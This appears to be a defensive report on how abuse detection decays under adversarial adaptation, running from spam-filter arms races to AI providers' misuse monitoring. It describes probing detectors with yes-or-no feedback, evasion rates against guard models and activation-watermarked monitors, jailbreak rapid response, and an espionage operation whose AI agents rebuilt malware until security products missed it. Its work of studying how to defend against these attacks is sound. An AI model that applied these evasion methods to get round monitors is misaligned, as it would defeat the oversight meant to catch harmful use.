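An operator who decides to continue has to choose what to change. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treat this as a game in which every feature of a message has a price. The defender uses naive Bayes, a simple kind of classifier that was then standard in spam filters. It gives each feature of a message, such as the presence of the word "free", a number of points:

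points = log(share of spam with the feature / share of legitimate email with the feature)

The filter adds up the points for a message's features and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. Features that are more common in legitimate email have negative points, which lower the total.

The adversary knows the points, the threshold and the price of each change. For a message that is over the threshold, the adversary looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings it under, and makes them only if they cost less than the adversary gains by getting the message through. Suppose a message is 3 points over. Adding an innocent word takes off 1 point and costs the spammer 1 cent, while removing the product's name takes off 3 points but costs 50 cents in lost sales. The spammer adds three words for 3 cents. If getting the message through is worth only 2 cents, the spammer makes no changes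 and accepts that the filter will block it. (These prices are invented too.)

The product's name is the more informative feature here, since the spammer can hardly sell anything without it. But the filter adds up the points from every feature, so a few words that are easy to add can cancel out the evidence from a feature that is hard to drop. A provider that combines signals into one score has the same problem if it lets signs of innocence that take almost no effort to produce offset signs of misuse that are hard to remove.

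Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. They simulated a spammer who valued each delivered message at 20 units, and they varied the rules on what the spammer could change. They also built a second filter that took the spammer's strategy into account, and they counted how many spam messages each filter missed.

| What the spammer could do | Ordinary filter | Adversary-aware filter |
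|---|---|---|
| Send the original message | 94 | Not tested |
| Add words, at 1 unit per word | 481 | 93 |
| Add words, at 0.1 units per character | 477 | 94 |
| Replace words with synonyms, at 1 unit per word | 408 | 164 |

For each message that looks legitimate, the adversary-aware filter works out which spam messages a rational spammer would have disguised to look exactly like it. If there are enough of them, the filter blocks the message. An email that falls just under the threshold because of a few unusually innocent words therefore becomes suspicious. False positives didn't rise, and mostly fell from one or two to zero, because the filter was built on the assumption that spammers disguise their messages, so it could be more lenient with legitimate ones that looked a little like spam.

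This result strongly favours the defender, largely because of its assumptions. The defender is assumed to know exactly how burdensome each change is for the spammer. The spammer is assumed to believe that the old filter is still running, so the defender moves last.

Dalvi and colleagues ran repeated rounds of a game between a spammer and a spam filter, and neither side settled on a fixed strategy. The spammer added words that the filter treated as signs of legitimate mail. Those words then appeared in a lot of spam, so the retrained filter stopped treating them that way, and the spammer dropped them. The next round of training data had no spam containing the words, so the filter treated them as signs of legitimate mail again, and the spammer went back to using them. The filter's performance alternated between two levels for as long as the game ran. A defender who retrains only on the latest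 data can therefore lose protection against an old trick shortly before spammers return to it.

### What yes-or-no answers give away

Real adversaries don't know a filter's points and threshold, but a spammer can open an account behind the filter, send test messages to it and see which ones arrive. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied how much an adversary can learn when each test gives only a yes or a no. The adversary only needs one disguise that works and serves its purposes nearly as well as the best possible one, which is much easier to find than a reconstruction of the whole filter.

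Lowd and Meek proved that the number of tests an adversary needs against filters that add up points stays manageable as the number of features grows. If each feature is either present or absent and every change counts equally, the adversary can always find a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. Lowd and Meek then simulated the search against two filters trained on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. More than half of the disguises needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum, and the worst needed 50% more. The median number of tests ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and on which words the adversary tried. These figures exclude searches that never got started, which were 16% of attempts against one filter and 28% against the other.

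A spammer could afford thousands of tests because sending a message to one's own mailbox costs almost nothing. On a model API, each test is a request that the provider can log, from an account that it can ban. If one test in ten cost the operator a $5 account, 9,000 tests would cost $4,500 and 261,000 would cost about $130,000. Responses such as error messages and warnings give the operator the same information as a ban but leave the account open. A provider may well accept this because warnings are fairer to innocent customers.

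These numbers are only a rough guide to modern systems. Lowd and Meek note that their search was simple rather than efficient, and that an adversary who knows the field could need far fewer tests. But their filters never changed during the search, and they leave open whether what an adversary learns about a filter would stay useful if the defender retrained it often.

### Which spam tricks died out

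Spammers' behaviour varied more than these models suggest. *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (Pu and Webb, 2006) tracked spam tricks over several years using SpamAssassin, a free filter that runs hundreds of tests on each message. Each test looks for one feature of how spammers write or format messages, and the tests are public, so spammers can read them. Pu and Webb plotted how much of each month's spam triggered each test. *Spam Construction Trends* (Irwin and Friedman, 2008) reports that 236 of the 495 tests (48%) showed extinction, meaning that the trick fell to zero or nearly zero during the study. Another 64 (13%) showed co-existence, meaning that spammers kept using the trick although the filter could detect it. The remaining 195 (39%) fluctuated or showed a mixture of trends.

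Irwin and Friedman repeated the exercise with 169,274 spam messages that reached South African mail servers between 2003 and 2007. They classed 51% of SpamAssassin tests as extinct, 31% as co-existing and 18% as mixed. Their extinction figure agrees well with Pu and Webb's, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems. Pu and Webb hadn't published their rules for sorting the trends, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own, which could class a trick as extinct even if it had hardly ever appeared in their mail. They also used a different version of SpamAssassin, with many different tests.

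Neither count shows that filters caused the extinctions, since spammers also drop a trick when they change software or start selling something else. To look for the effect of filters, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six versions of SpamAssassin, released from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010 (*Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, 2010). They could then compare a trick's popularity before and after the release of the first version that detected it.

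Most tricks became less common after SpamAssassin began to detect them. Using HTML code to disguise words, for example, became popular in 2003 and then slowly declined. Guerra and colleagues found that the relevant tests first appeared in the June 2004 release, and take this as support for Pu and Webb's view that detection led spammers to drop the trick. But the decline had begun by the end of 2003, about six months before the release. Other filters may have detected the trick earlier, or spammers may have had some other reason to drop it. There is also a selection effect, as with published indicators of compromise, because developers tend to write a test for a trick when it is popular, and popular tricks often become less popular anyway.

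The use of illegal characters in spam subject lines dipped after SpamAssassin began to detect them in 2003, then rose above its earlier level, and fell again only after 2008. A filter adds up evidence from many tests, so a trick that triggers one test may still be worth using if it gets the message past other filters.

Whole filter releases went out of date quickly. The January 2007 release had more matching tests than any other release for over 65% of spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of spam from 2007. Guerra and colleagues conclude that spammers started to adapt as soon as a release came out. That may be true, but developers had based the release's tests on the previous year's spam, so it would have fitted that spam best even if spammers hadn't reacted to it. The drop combines adaptation with ordinary change in spam, and this method can't separate them.

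Spammers never entirely abandoned old tricks, though. In 2010, the newest release best matched about 60% of spam, and older releases did better on the rest. Some spammers probably still used old software or didn't know that their methods were outdated. Guerra and colleagues also saw a rise in 2010 in the share of spam that the 2007 release matched best, and they suggest that spammers had returned to a tactic that the newest release no longer detected well. This looks like the cycle in Dalvi and colleagues' simulation, and it is a reason to keep old tests, or at least to check occasionally whether they have become useful again.

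### Addresses that attackers use for a day

Citing spam research in their study of published indicators, Bouwman and colleagues report that constant blocking of spam servers led criminals to move rapidly from one to the next, using 66% of abusive IP addresses for only one day.

*The Abuse Sharing Economy* (Thomas, Amira and colleagues, 2016) studied 45 million IP addresses that six Google services had reported for abuse between 7 and 21 April 2015. Some had sent spam email, while others had created fake accounts, posted spam comments, added fake likes to YouTube videos, hosted malware or repeatedly failed tests meant to tell humans from machines. Overall, 66% of the addresses were active on only one day of the period. Excluding email spam and malware hosting, the share was 75–80%, which implies that it was much lower for email spam, probably around half.

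Thomas and colleagues also suggest that most of the turnover happens because internet providers often give customers' devices new addresses. An infected computer may therefore go on sending spam from a different address without the criminal doing anything. Devices that used Google every day went through an average of 20 addresses in two weeks.

But reassignment can't be the whole explanation. Thomas and colleagues picked out addresses that had probably stayed with one customer, because the same legitimate user had appeared there for at least a week. Outside email spam and malware hosting, attackers used 72–80% of these addresses for only one day, almost the same share as for addresses in general. Attackers may have moved on to avoid detection, or the owners may have cleaned their computers. So the data are compatible with the tactic that Bouwman and colleagues describe, but they don't establish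 that blocking caused it.

The 66% figure also counts every address equally, however many messages it sent. The busiest 1% of addresses sent 82% of the spam that reached Gmail, and about half of those addresses were active on all 14 days. So although the typical address was short-lived, much of the spam came from addresses that lasted. A defender who discarded every address after a day would lose some of the most useful ones.

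Indicators' short lives still make them harder to share in time. Bouwman and colleagues cite a study of a managed security service in which a new detection rule produced most of its alerts in its first week. They expect sharing to become even harder if attackers keep resources for less time, and they recommend putting more effort into searching stored records for past activity. On an AI platform, such a search may also find an operator's current accounts through their connection to an old one. But stored records include those of innocent customers, and privacy law may limit how long a company can keep them.

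### How defenders can slow the cycle down

Providers can slow the cycle by making the cause of a ban harder to find. If a provider bans an account seconds after a particular request, the operator has a good idea of what triggered the ban. Collecting a week's cases and banning the accounts together forces the operator to search a week of activity, across accounts that may have shown several different signals.

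Delaying bans allows more misuse in the meantime. Suppose, in another invented example, that a signal appears on an account's first day. If the provider bans accounts once a week instead of immediately, the average account lasts about four and a half days instead of one. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how quickly operators learn what triggers the bans. Suppose an operator facing immediate bans works this out after five accounts, and each later account lasts ten days. Then 100 accounts produce 955 days of misuse, compared with 450 under weekly bans if the operator never works it out. But if the operator wouldn't have worked it out under immediate bans either, those bans would have limited misuse to 100 days, and the weekly schedule allows 350 extra days with no benefit.

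Delaying a ban therefore makes most sense when the signal is valuable, an operator who identifies it can easily change it, and each day of misuse does little harm. It is a bad idea when a user seems to be preparing a physical attack. It is unclear whether anyone has measured how much longer a signal stays useful when bans are delayed, so a provider that delays them is mostly relying on judgement.

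Facebook avoided part of this trade-off by hiding a suspected phisher's messages from the intended victims while leaving them visible to the phisher. This stopped the harm without alerting the attacker. It is harder to do with an AI model, because the attacker receives the answer directly and will notice if it is missing. A provider could secretly give suspected accounts worse answers, but a customer flagged by mistake would then get bad work without knowing there was anything to appeal.

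Another option is to keep the features secret. The developers of SpamAssassin, whose tests were public, argued about this, and one of them looked up the history of a test that had done well. *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (jmason.ie, 2005) describes this test, which looked for a particular format of MIME boundary, the line that separates the parts of an email. It matched 17.5% of the spam in a large collection from January 2004 to May 2005, and no legitimate messages. The developer chose it to show that some very successful tests can last a long time after publication, so it isn't evidence of how the average public test fares. A plausible reason for its success is that the sender's software writes the boundary, and many spammers couldn't change the software or never looked at that part of the message.

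Keeping a signal secret also gives limited protection, because the adversary in Lowd and Meek's study needed only to see which messages got through. A provider can make an adversary's tests less informative by varying its checks according to a secret key. But when a signal is secret, customers can't tell which innocent behaviour to avoid, outside researchers can't check whether the signal is fair, and other providers can't use it.

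### Targeting something scarce

A defender can also focus on things that are hard for an adversary to replace. The best-known example is *Click Trajectories* (2011), in which Kirill Levchenko and colleagues traced everything a spammer needs to turn a message into a sale. They used three months of spam data, visited the advertised sites, and made more than 100 purchases to see who handled the payments. Web addresses and servers were plentiful, but a handful of banks processed the payments for 95% of the spam-advertised drugs, counterfeit goods and software in the study. A spammer can register a new web address in minutes, but finding a bank that will accept the business takes much longer. Pressure on a few banks could therefore disrupt spam sales more than blocking thousands of addresses.

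Email providers don't control banks, so the approach requires cooperation from banks, card networks, and the companies whose brands the spammers imitate. It works only while replacements remain scarce.

Many websites ask new users to verify a phone number, on the theory that numbers cost money and are hard to get in bulk. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), also led by Kurt Thomas, followed the black market in verified Google accounts for ten months. His team bought 4,695 accounts and examined a sample of 300,000 that Google had disabled for abuse. Sellers had found cheap supplies of numbers, including free internet phone services, and the market price of accounts fell by 30–40%. The fall stopped when Google penalised verifications from the phone carriers that sellers abused most. So the barrier to mass sign-ups depended on the price of the cheapest number Google would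 accept, and Google could raise that barrier again without abandoning phone verification.

Prices like these help defenders because they reflect changes that defenders' own records may miss. If a provider adds a check and the black-market price of accounts doesn't move, sellers have probably found a cheap way around it. A price rise suggests that the check is making accounts harder to supply, though a surge in demand could have the same effect.

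The market for criminal services helps both attackers and defenders. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues, 2015) describes how criminals assemble new schemes from dozens of components bought from specialists. An operator who can buy accounts doesn't need to know how to create them and can survive bans more easily. But many operators may then depend on the same few sellers, so a measure that hurts one seller can affect all its customers at once. Checks on scarce resources also burden honest people, such as those who have no bank card or whose only phone number comes from a carrier with a bad reputation.

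### Where the comparison with model APIs fails

A spam message has to reach a recipient, who can complain about it. Stein and colleagues count such complaints among Facebook's main advantages over attackers. They found complaints especially effective against malware that posts from the victim's own computer, where the network address doesn't reveal the attack. Researchers can also set up email addresses purely to collect spam and measure how much of it a filter would miss. Guerra and colleagues used an archive of spam collected from such addresses.

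When a mail service's spam filter stops working, its users will complain within hours, but an AI provider whose misuse detection fails may hear nothing. A model's answer goes to the person who asked for it, and someone who gets help with malware has no reason to report it. There may be no victim until weeks later, on a network the provider can't see. Providers have a better chance of learning what they missed when the misuse becomes public, as with phishing messages and fake news sites.

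Wording is also probably easier to change on a model API than it was in email. Spammers who reword a message risk losing customers, because the same text has to pass the filter and persuade the reader. Someone who rewords a prompt needs only a usable answer. However, the task they want done may be just as hard to change as the spammer's product.

The break-even calculation also carries over to only some kinds of misuse. Illicit distillation resembles spam because it takes a very large number of answers, and losing accounts early raises the cost of each one. But someone who needs a single dangerous answer may get it within an account's first hour. Banning the account the next day would have almost no effect on them, so the provider's best chance is to stop that answer.

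The spammers in these studies had to do much of the adapting themselves or wait for somebody to sell them better software. The Russian operation GTG-20006 gave this work to AI agents. Its cycle of testing and rebuilding malware is the same kind of search that Lowd and Meek simulated, in which a program uses a detector's yes-or-no results to select the next attempt. Attackers can often run security products on their own machines, where nobody else sees the failed attempts. But to test an AI provider's safeguards, they usually have to send requests to the provider, which gives it a chance to notice the testing before they find something that works.

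## Prompts, strings and writing style

An operator who suspects that a prompt gave them away can reword it in seconds. Whether this helps depends on how the provider compares texts. Some methods match only exact copies, while others match similar wording, meaning or purpose. A broader method takes more rewording to escape, but it usually flags more innocent prompts too.

### Four ways to match a text

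Suppose a provider wants to find other versions of this harmless prompt: "Write a polite email asking my landlord to fix the broken heater before Friday." One user changes only "heater" to "boiler". Another rewords the whole prompt: "The heating in my flat has stopped working. Draft a courteous note to the owner requesting a repair this week."

The narrowest method is exact matching, in which the provider searches for a known string or checks its hash against a list. This misses any text that has been reworded or lightly edited, even if the only change is an added comma. False alarms are rare if the text is long and unusual. They are more common if it is short or popular, because thousands of people may paste the same prompt from a website.

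Near-duplicate matching measures how much wording two texts share. A common method splits each text into overlapping three-word runs, such as "write a polite" and "a polite email", then divides the number of runs found in both texts by the number of distinct runs across the two. The original prompt has 14 words, so it has 12 runs. Changing "heater" to "boiler" alters three of them, so the two versions share 9 of 15 distinct runs and score 60%. The full rewording shares no runs with the original and scores zero.

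Changing one word lowers the score much less in a long prompt than in a short one. A one-word change in the middle of a 500-word prompt leaves the score at about 99%, so the method works well on the long instructions that people write for AI agents. But the method ignores meaning, so people who use the same template for different purposes cause false alarms. For example, when a tenant changes "heater" to "window", the new prompt still scores 60% even though the request is different.

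Embeddings track meaning more closely. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The provider compares two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated, and flags a prompt if the similarity is above some threshold. The light edit and the full rewording would probably both score high. So might "What are my rights if my landlord won't fix the heater?", which is a different request about the same subject. Similarly, a request to write a phishing email may score close to a request to explain how to recognise one. The method fails when an operator's requests no longer resemble the original in meaning, for example when the operator splits a task into many harmless-looking requests.

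Embeddings can also help a provider find misuse that it has no example of. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a system at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, that gives each conversation a novelty score:

novelty = 1 − average cosine similarity to the ten nearest training examples

If those ten similarities average 0.7, the score is 0.3. The system keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of the training examples and groups similar ones together. Once a group has at least 30 conversations, staff review it to decide whether it shows a new kind of harm or simply comes from a new kind of customer.

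The broadest method is a trained classifier, which learns from many labelled examples instead of comparing each text with one original. It could learn to accept both rewordings and reject the question about tenants' rights if it had enough examples of repair requests and of other letters and questions about housing. It scores each text, and the provider chooses the threshold for flagging. It is most likely to fail on prompts unlike its training examples, and its false alarms tend to come from innocent prompts that closely resemble harmful ones.

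Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a system for blocking dangerous chemistry questions raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Anthropic system that flagged only 0.05% of real traffic, or one exchange in 2,000. A classifier that needs very little computing power screens every exchange, using numbers the model already computes as it writes, and passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more. Together they need about a fortieth of the computing power of a single large classifier that the team had tested earlier.

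These rates are low partly because few people have an innocent reason to ask for the details of a chemical or biological weapon. Phishing emails resemble ordinary marketing, and hacking scripts resemble the ones system administrators write, so a classifier for scams or hacking would probably flag more innocent users to catch the same share of misuse.

Defenders can also combine methods. In NOVA, an open-source tool for searching prompts, a single rule can include keywords, a phrase to match by meaning (with an adjustable similarity threshold), and a description for a language model to judge the prompt against.

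### Why fixed text still turns up

Exact matching can still be useful even though changing a comma defeats it, because many operations run on software that sends the same prompt every time unless someone designs it to vary them. For instance, a distillation campaign linked to Alibaba reused a fixed prompt.

Malware can have the same weakness. Some malicious programs ask a language model to write their commands while they run, so the file may contain no malicious code for a security product to match. SentinelLABS's *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys* points out that such a program still has to carry its prompts and a means of reaching the model, usually an API key. SentinelLABS searched a year of files on VirusTotal for text formatted like a major AI company's keys. It found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys, and almost all the files were harmless. Many probably came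 from developers who left a key in an app by mistake.

The format of a key shows only that a program uses a model, so it is a poor signal of malice. SentinelLABS got better results by starting with the files that contained the most keys, because known malware carried several. This is how it found MalTerminal, a program that uses GPT-4 to generate ransomware or code that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. MalTerminal may be the earliest known malware of this type, because it used a web address that OpenAI retired in November 2023. The researchers found no sign that anyone had used it in an attack. They also searched files for prompts, had a language model score each prompt as malicious or harmless, and found many more hacking tools.

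A provider that obtains such a program can search its own traffic for the prompts inside it. Every copy of that version sends the same text, so the operator can change it only by distributing a new version. The search requires few resources and, if the prompt is distinctive, will rarely flag anyone else.

Fixed prompts seem to last mainly because operators have had little reason to vary them, and that could easily change. PromptSteal, malware linked to the Russian hacking group APT28, carried 284 API keys, probably so that it would keep working if somebody blocked a few. A developer could store many versions of each prompt for the same reason, and a language model could write them.

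A fixed prompt may also belong to a public tool. Anthropic reports that attackers can now download ready-made frameworks for running attacks with AI agents, such as PentAGI. Authorized security testers can download them too. A match on a framework's standard instructions would identify the tool, but not who is using it or why.

### Style marks

Model output also has stylistic patterns, such as frequent use of certain words and punctuation. A provider already knows that a model wrote the answers on its own platform, so these patterns are more useful to others, such as a social network looking for fake accounts. They can also help a provider's investigators recognise its model's output elsewhere.

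The best-known mark is the em dash, which ChatGPT used so often that people discussed it online as a sign of AI writing. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that scammers who were probably based in Cambodia had told the model to remove em dashes. OpenAI takes this as a sign that they knew about the discussion. The same report describes a Chinese influence operation, which OpenAI named "Nine—emdash Line", that left the dashes in.

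Two cases can't show how many operators adapted, but they show that em dashes stopped being a useful signal for some operators while remaining useful for others. Em dashes were never a precise signal of misuse, since many people use them and most AI-written text is harmless. The provider can see the instruction to remove them, but plenty of students and marketers probably give the same instruction.

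*Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) has better data on how quickly academics dropped such marks, based on word counts from about 1.3 million research paper abstracts from 2018 to 2024. Words such as "delve" and "intricate" became much more common after ChatGPT appeared. In March and April 2024, researchers publicly identified several of these words as signs of AI use, and the words began to appear less often almost at once. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours, kept becoming more common.

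Geng and Trotta think that authors started to avoid the words with a bad reputation. Another study attributed the decline to a new version of ChatGPT released in May 2024, but Geng and Trotta reply that the fall would then have come later. They give two possible reasons why "significant" survived: it is too common to arouse suspicion, and fewer people had heard that it was a sign of AI use. By January 2025, their paper identifying it had 11 citations, while the two papers that drew attention to the more notorious words had 87 and 58.

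All of this is plausible, although the researchers who wrote these abstracts weren't trying to escape a ban, so their speed is only a rough guide to how fast a scammer would react. The word "significant" has lasted for the same reason it is a weak signal. Its frequency can show that AI use is rising across thousands of abstracts, but it is almost no help in judging a single one.

A model's overall style may be harder to remove than any one word. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained classifiers to tell which of several models had written a text. The classifiers could still identify the model after another model had paraphrased the text, translated it into Chinese or summarised it in a paragraph, so some of the differences must be in content as well as wording. But the test used a known list of models, and nobody in it was trying to avoid detection. Identifying the model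 also doesn't show that anyone misused it.

### Malware rebuilt until nothing detects it

Malware signatures can lose their value faster than any of these marks if an attacker automates changing the files. The clearest example is GTG-20006, the Russian espionage operation whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. Anthropic considers the operation consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group also known as APT29. Anthropic's investigators identified more than 20 targets, including government ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

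After each detection, the agents worked out which part of the tool had triggered it and changed that part. Once a version escaped detection, it went onto a disposable server, ready for use. People intervened mainly to edit the "skills", reusable instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Some of the malware also blocked security updates on victims' computers, so those computers wouldn't receive a new signature even after a security company published it.

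If agents can rework a tool with little effort, a new static signature may catch little beyond the copies already in circulation. It would still help defenders clean up infected machines and search old records. Anthropic doesn't report how long a rebuild took or how soon security products detected the new version, so we can't estimate from this case how long file signatures stay useful.

The case also doesn't show that prompts are equally short-lived. The operation changed its malware in response to other companies' security products, whose verdicts its agents could check repeatedly. Anthropic's account doesn't mention the operation rewording prompts to escape Anthropic's own monitoring. The skills were fixed text that the workflows reused until somebody edited it. They might have made a good signature, at least for near-duplicate matching, but Anthropic doesn't say what first drew its attention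 to the operation.

### Retraining from a few examples

Defenders can use automation too. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed accepting that some jailbreaks will get through and blocking each new kind as soon as somebody notices it. One example is not enough to train a classifier, so they had a language model write up to 1,000 more in the same style. If the example were the heater prompt, the model might produce polite emails to a landlord about a leaking tap or a faulty lock. For a jailbreak, it kept the method of persuasion and changed the harmful request.

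Peng and colleagues tested this on six kinds of jailbreak, with one example of each. A classifier retrained on the generated examples cut the success rate of the same kinds of jailbreak more than 240-fold, and that of altered versions more than 15-fold. The team also tried text patterns written by a language model, and a simple classifier based on embeddings. The patterns cut the success rate of the original kinds more than 15-fold, but both methods lost much more of their effect on altered versions than the retrained classifier did. When the classifier was retrained without the generated examples, an average of 12% of attacks succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with them.

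All the methods increased refusals of harmless prompts, though the retrained classifier added very few. The test may understate this increase for the classifier, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge, because it was trained partly on harmless prompts from the same collection. The researchers also chose the altered jailbreaks in advance, so no attacker was adapting to the new defence. The approach depends on noticing the first successful jailbreaks, which makes it a poor fit for cases where a single answer could do great harm.

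Later systems retrain continuously. Piet and colleagues' detector, for example, learned each week from its own classifications. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that treats unfamiliar-looking prompts as possible attacks and updates itself on them. The classifier reached its best performance against a new kind of jailbreak after a median of two updates, though the hardest kinds took up to 38. Its F1 score on familiar prompts stayed at about 0.85, so the updates didn't make it worse at classifying them.

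Ming and colleagues report on a system in commercial use. When staff at Sangfor confirm a new threat, they supply at least 30 examples, and AI agents then generate about 4,000 harmful and harmless training samples, check them and retrain the classifier. Many of the harmless samples are designed to resemble the harmful ones. The process takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, whereas staff used to need 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026 the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models couldn't write good training samples.

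For two of the threats, Ming and colleagues give coverage and false positive rates for the original classifier and the retrained one.

| Threat | Coverage before | Coverage after | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with gambling | 42.6% | 98.9% | 17.8% | 1.5% |
| Jailbreaks that use role-play | 97.4% | 97.7% | 66.9% | 1.7% |

The original classifier missed most of the gambling requests, so retraining mainly helped it catch more of them. It already caught nearly all the role-play jailbreaks, but only because it flagged most prompts in that test, including two thirds of the harmless ones. On that test, retraining helped almost entirely by reducing false positives.

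Ming and colleagues also tested the classifier from *AdaptiveGuard*. It never adapted to two kinds of misinformation, because the prompts looked like ordinary text and didn't trigger an update. Sangfor's staff avoid this problem by taking leads from customers and other sources, as well as from the novelty score. They also confirm each threat by hand, which makes it harder for an attacker to corrupt the classifier with misleading examples.

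The 16-to-24-hour period starts when staff begin to confirm a threat, so it excludes the time taken to notice it. It also measures how fast the defender adapts, not how long each update stays useful. The final classifier still did well on the earliest threats, but it was tested on the same prompts as before, so that result doesn't cover attackers who had since changed their methods.

### Monitoring tied to a secret key

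Attackers who can get a copy of a company's classifier can privately test wordings against it, however often the company retrains it. Several widely used guard models, which are classifiers that screen prompts and answers, are free to download.

Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, try to prevent this by giving each provider a monitor that nobody else can copy. As a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The provider uses a secret key to choose a random direction in the space of activations, then trains the model slightly further so that its activations lean towards that direction when an answer breaks the provider's rules and away from it otherwise. To check an answer, the provider measures the activations' cosine similarity to the secret direction and averages it over the answer, giving more weight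 to later words. The monitor flags the answer if the average is above a threshold.

Attackers can know all of this and build a similar monitor with their own key. But wording that evades their monitor may not evade the provider's, because the two keys give different directions.

Aremu and colleagues compared their method with two guard models and with ActProbe, which reads activations but has no key. They set each monitor to flag 1% of harmless answers. The table gives each monitor's evasion rate, the share of harmful answers it failed to flag, under two versions of one automated attack. The first version was designed only to get a harmful answer, while the second was also designed to escape a stand-in for the monitor.

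| Monitor | What it reads | Evasion when the attack ignores the monitor | Evasion when the attack uses a stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | Text | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 88% | 79% |
| ActProbe | Activations | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermarking | Activations, with a secret key | 68% | 37% |

The 37% is an average over pairs of different keys, and individual pairs ranged from 24% to 59%. Designing the attack to escape four keys at once didn't help much. Only 16 of 1,000 candidate prompts escaped all four, and 6 of those 16 also escaped a fifth key, about the same as the 37% average.

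The 37% probably makes the method look better than it is. An attacker who knows that the monitor has a secret key can ignore the monitor, and the attack that did so escaped 68% of the time. The two versions used different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but 68% seems a fairer estimate of what a sensible attacker would achieve. The other monitors still did worse, with evasion rates of 88% to 93% in their worst results. Against three other kinds of attack that ignored the monitor, activation watermarking had evasion rates of 34% to 67%. It did better than every other monitor on two of them, but worse than ActProbe on the third.

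The test also assumes that attackers never find out whether the provider's monitor flagged them. A provider that bans or warns people soon after a flag gives attackers the yes-or-no answers that Lowd and Meek's adversary needed. Secret-key monitoring therefore works best when the provider responds to flags slowly or quietly. If the key leaks, the provider has to choose another and retrain the model.

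The experiments used a small open model, and another AI model judged which answers were harmful, so the results may not carry over to the large models that providers sell. The extra training also lowered the model's scores slightly, by up to 2.2 percentage points on a programming test. A 1% false positive rate is high for a monitor that checks every answer. On a million harmless answers a day, it would produce 10,000 false alarms, while a system with the flag rate Cunningham and colleagues report would flag about 500. A provider could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the monitor would then miss more harmful answers.

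## Accounts, payment details and network addresses

Rewording a prompt leaves the adversary's account, payment card and network address unchanged. A provider can block any of these, but the block works only until the adversary replaces what was blocked, so its value depends largely on what a replacement costs. It also depends on how many innocent customers share the blocked detail, because a provider can't lightly block something that thousands of them use.

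### What each identifier costs to replace

The times in the last column of this table are rough judgements, because no AI provider seems to have published measured ones.

| Identifier | What a replacement takes | Who else may be behind it | How long a block probably helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | A new sign-up, or a spare account opened earlier | Colleagues, or all the customers of a business | Minutes if the operator has spares, otherwise days |
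| Email address | A free sign-up with a mail service | Usually nobody | Minutes |
| Phone number | A new SIM card or a rented number | Relatives, and later the number's next owner | Hours to days |
| Payment card | A new card, a virtual card number or stolen details | Colleagues, or the real holder of a stolen card | Hours to weeks |
| IP address | Another connection, VPN or rented server | Anything from one household to thousands of strangers | About a day |
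| Device | Another machine, or software that disguises this one | Relatives, or other users of an office or library computer | Hours |

The cost of replacing a blocked account depends on which other details the provider blocks with it. Suppose an operator pays 5 cents for an email address, 50 cents for a phone number, $4 for a virtual card, $1 for a fresh IP address and 50 cents for a disguised device (all invented prices). If the provider blocks only the email address, the operator can reuse everything else and return for 5 cents. If it also blocks the phone number and the card, returning costs $4.55, and if it blocks all five, $6.05. Blocking the IP address and the device adds only $1.50, but it may shut out everyone else who shares them.

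Anthropic's 2026 report describes several operators who could easily get accounts. One person in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. An Iranian operator who built surveillance malware used free accounts spread over 16 organisations, so there was no payment card to block. Google's threat intelligence team has also seen attackers use publicly available software meant to open accounts automatically, complete the phone check and disguise the device.

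Some accounts belong to resellers, services that pass many customers' requests to a model through their own accounts, often without permission. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers, 116 of which had appeared at peer-reviewed conferences or in journals. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where the official services are restricted. Any of their requests that reached the provider did so under the reseller's name. Some may never have reached it, since 11 of the 24 reseller model connections tested in the study failed a check of whether the answers came from the advertised model. A provider that bans a reseller probably cuts off many ordinary researchers.

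One reseller account that Anthropic investigated served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer, a virologist, spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The account had been opened shortly before it was used, with a randomly generated email address. Those signup details were a reason to suspect the account, but they were not evidence about the virologist.

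Random-looking email addresses are weak evidence because people who care about privacy use them too. Phone numbers cost more, as the black market in verified Google accounts showed, but they don't reliably reveal where someone is. The Iranian propagandists in the same report registered with foreign numbers and hid their location with VPNs, but repeatedly named their cities and employers in conversation with Claude. A blocked number also becomes a worse signal over time, because phone companies eventually give old numbers to new customers.

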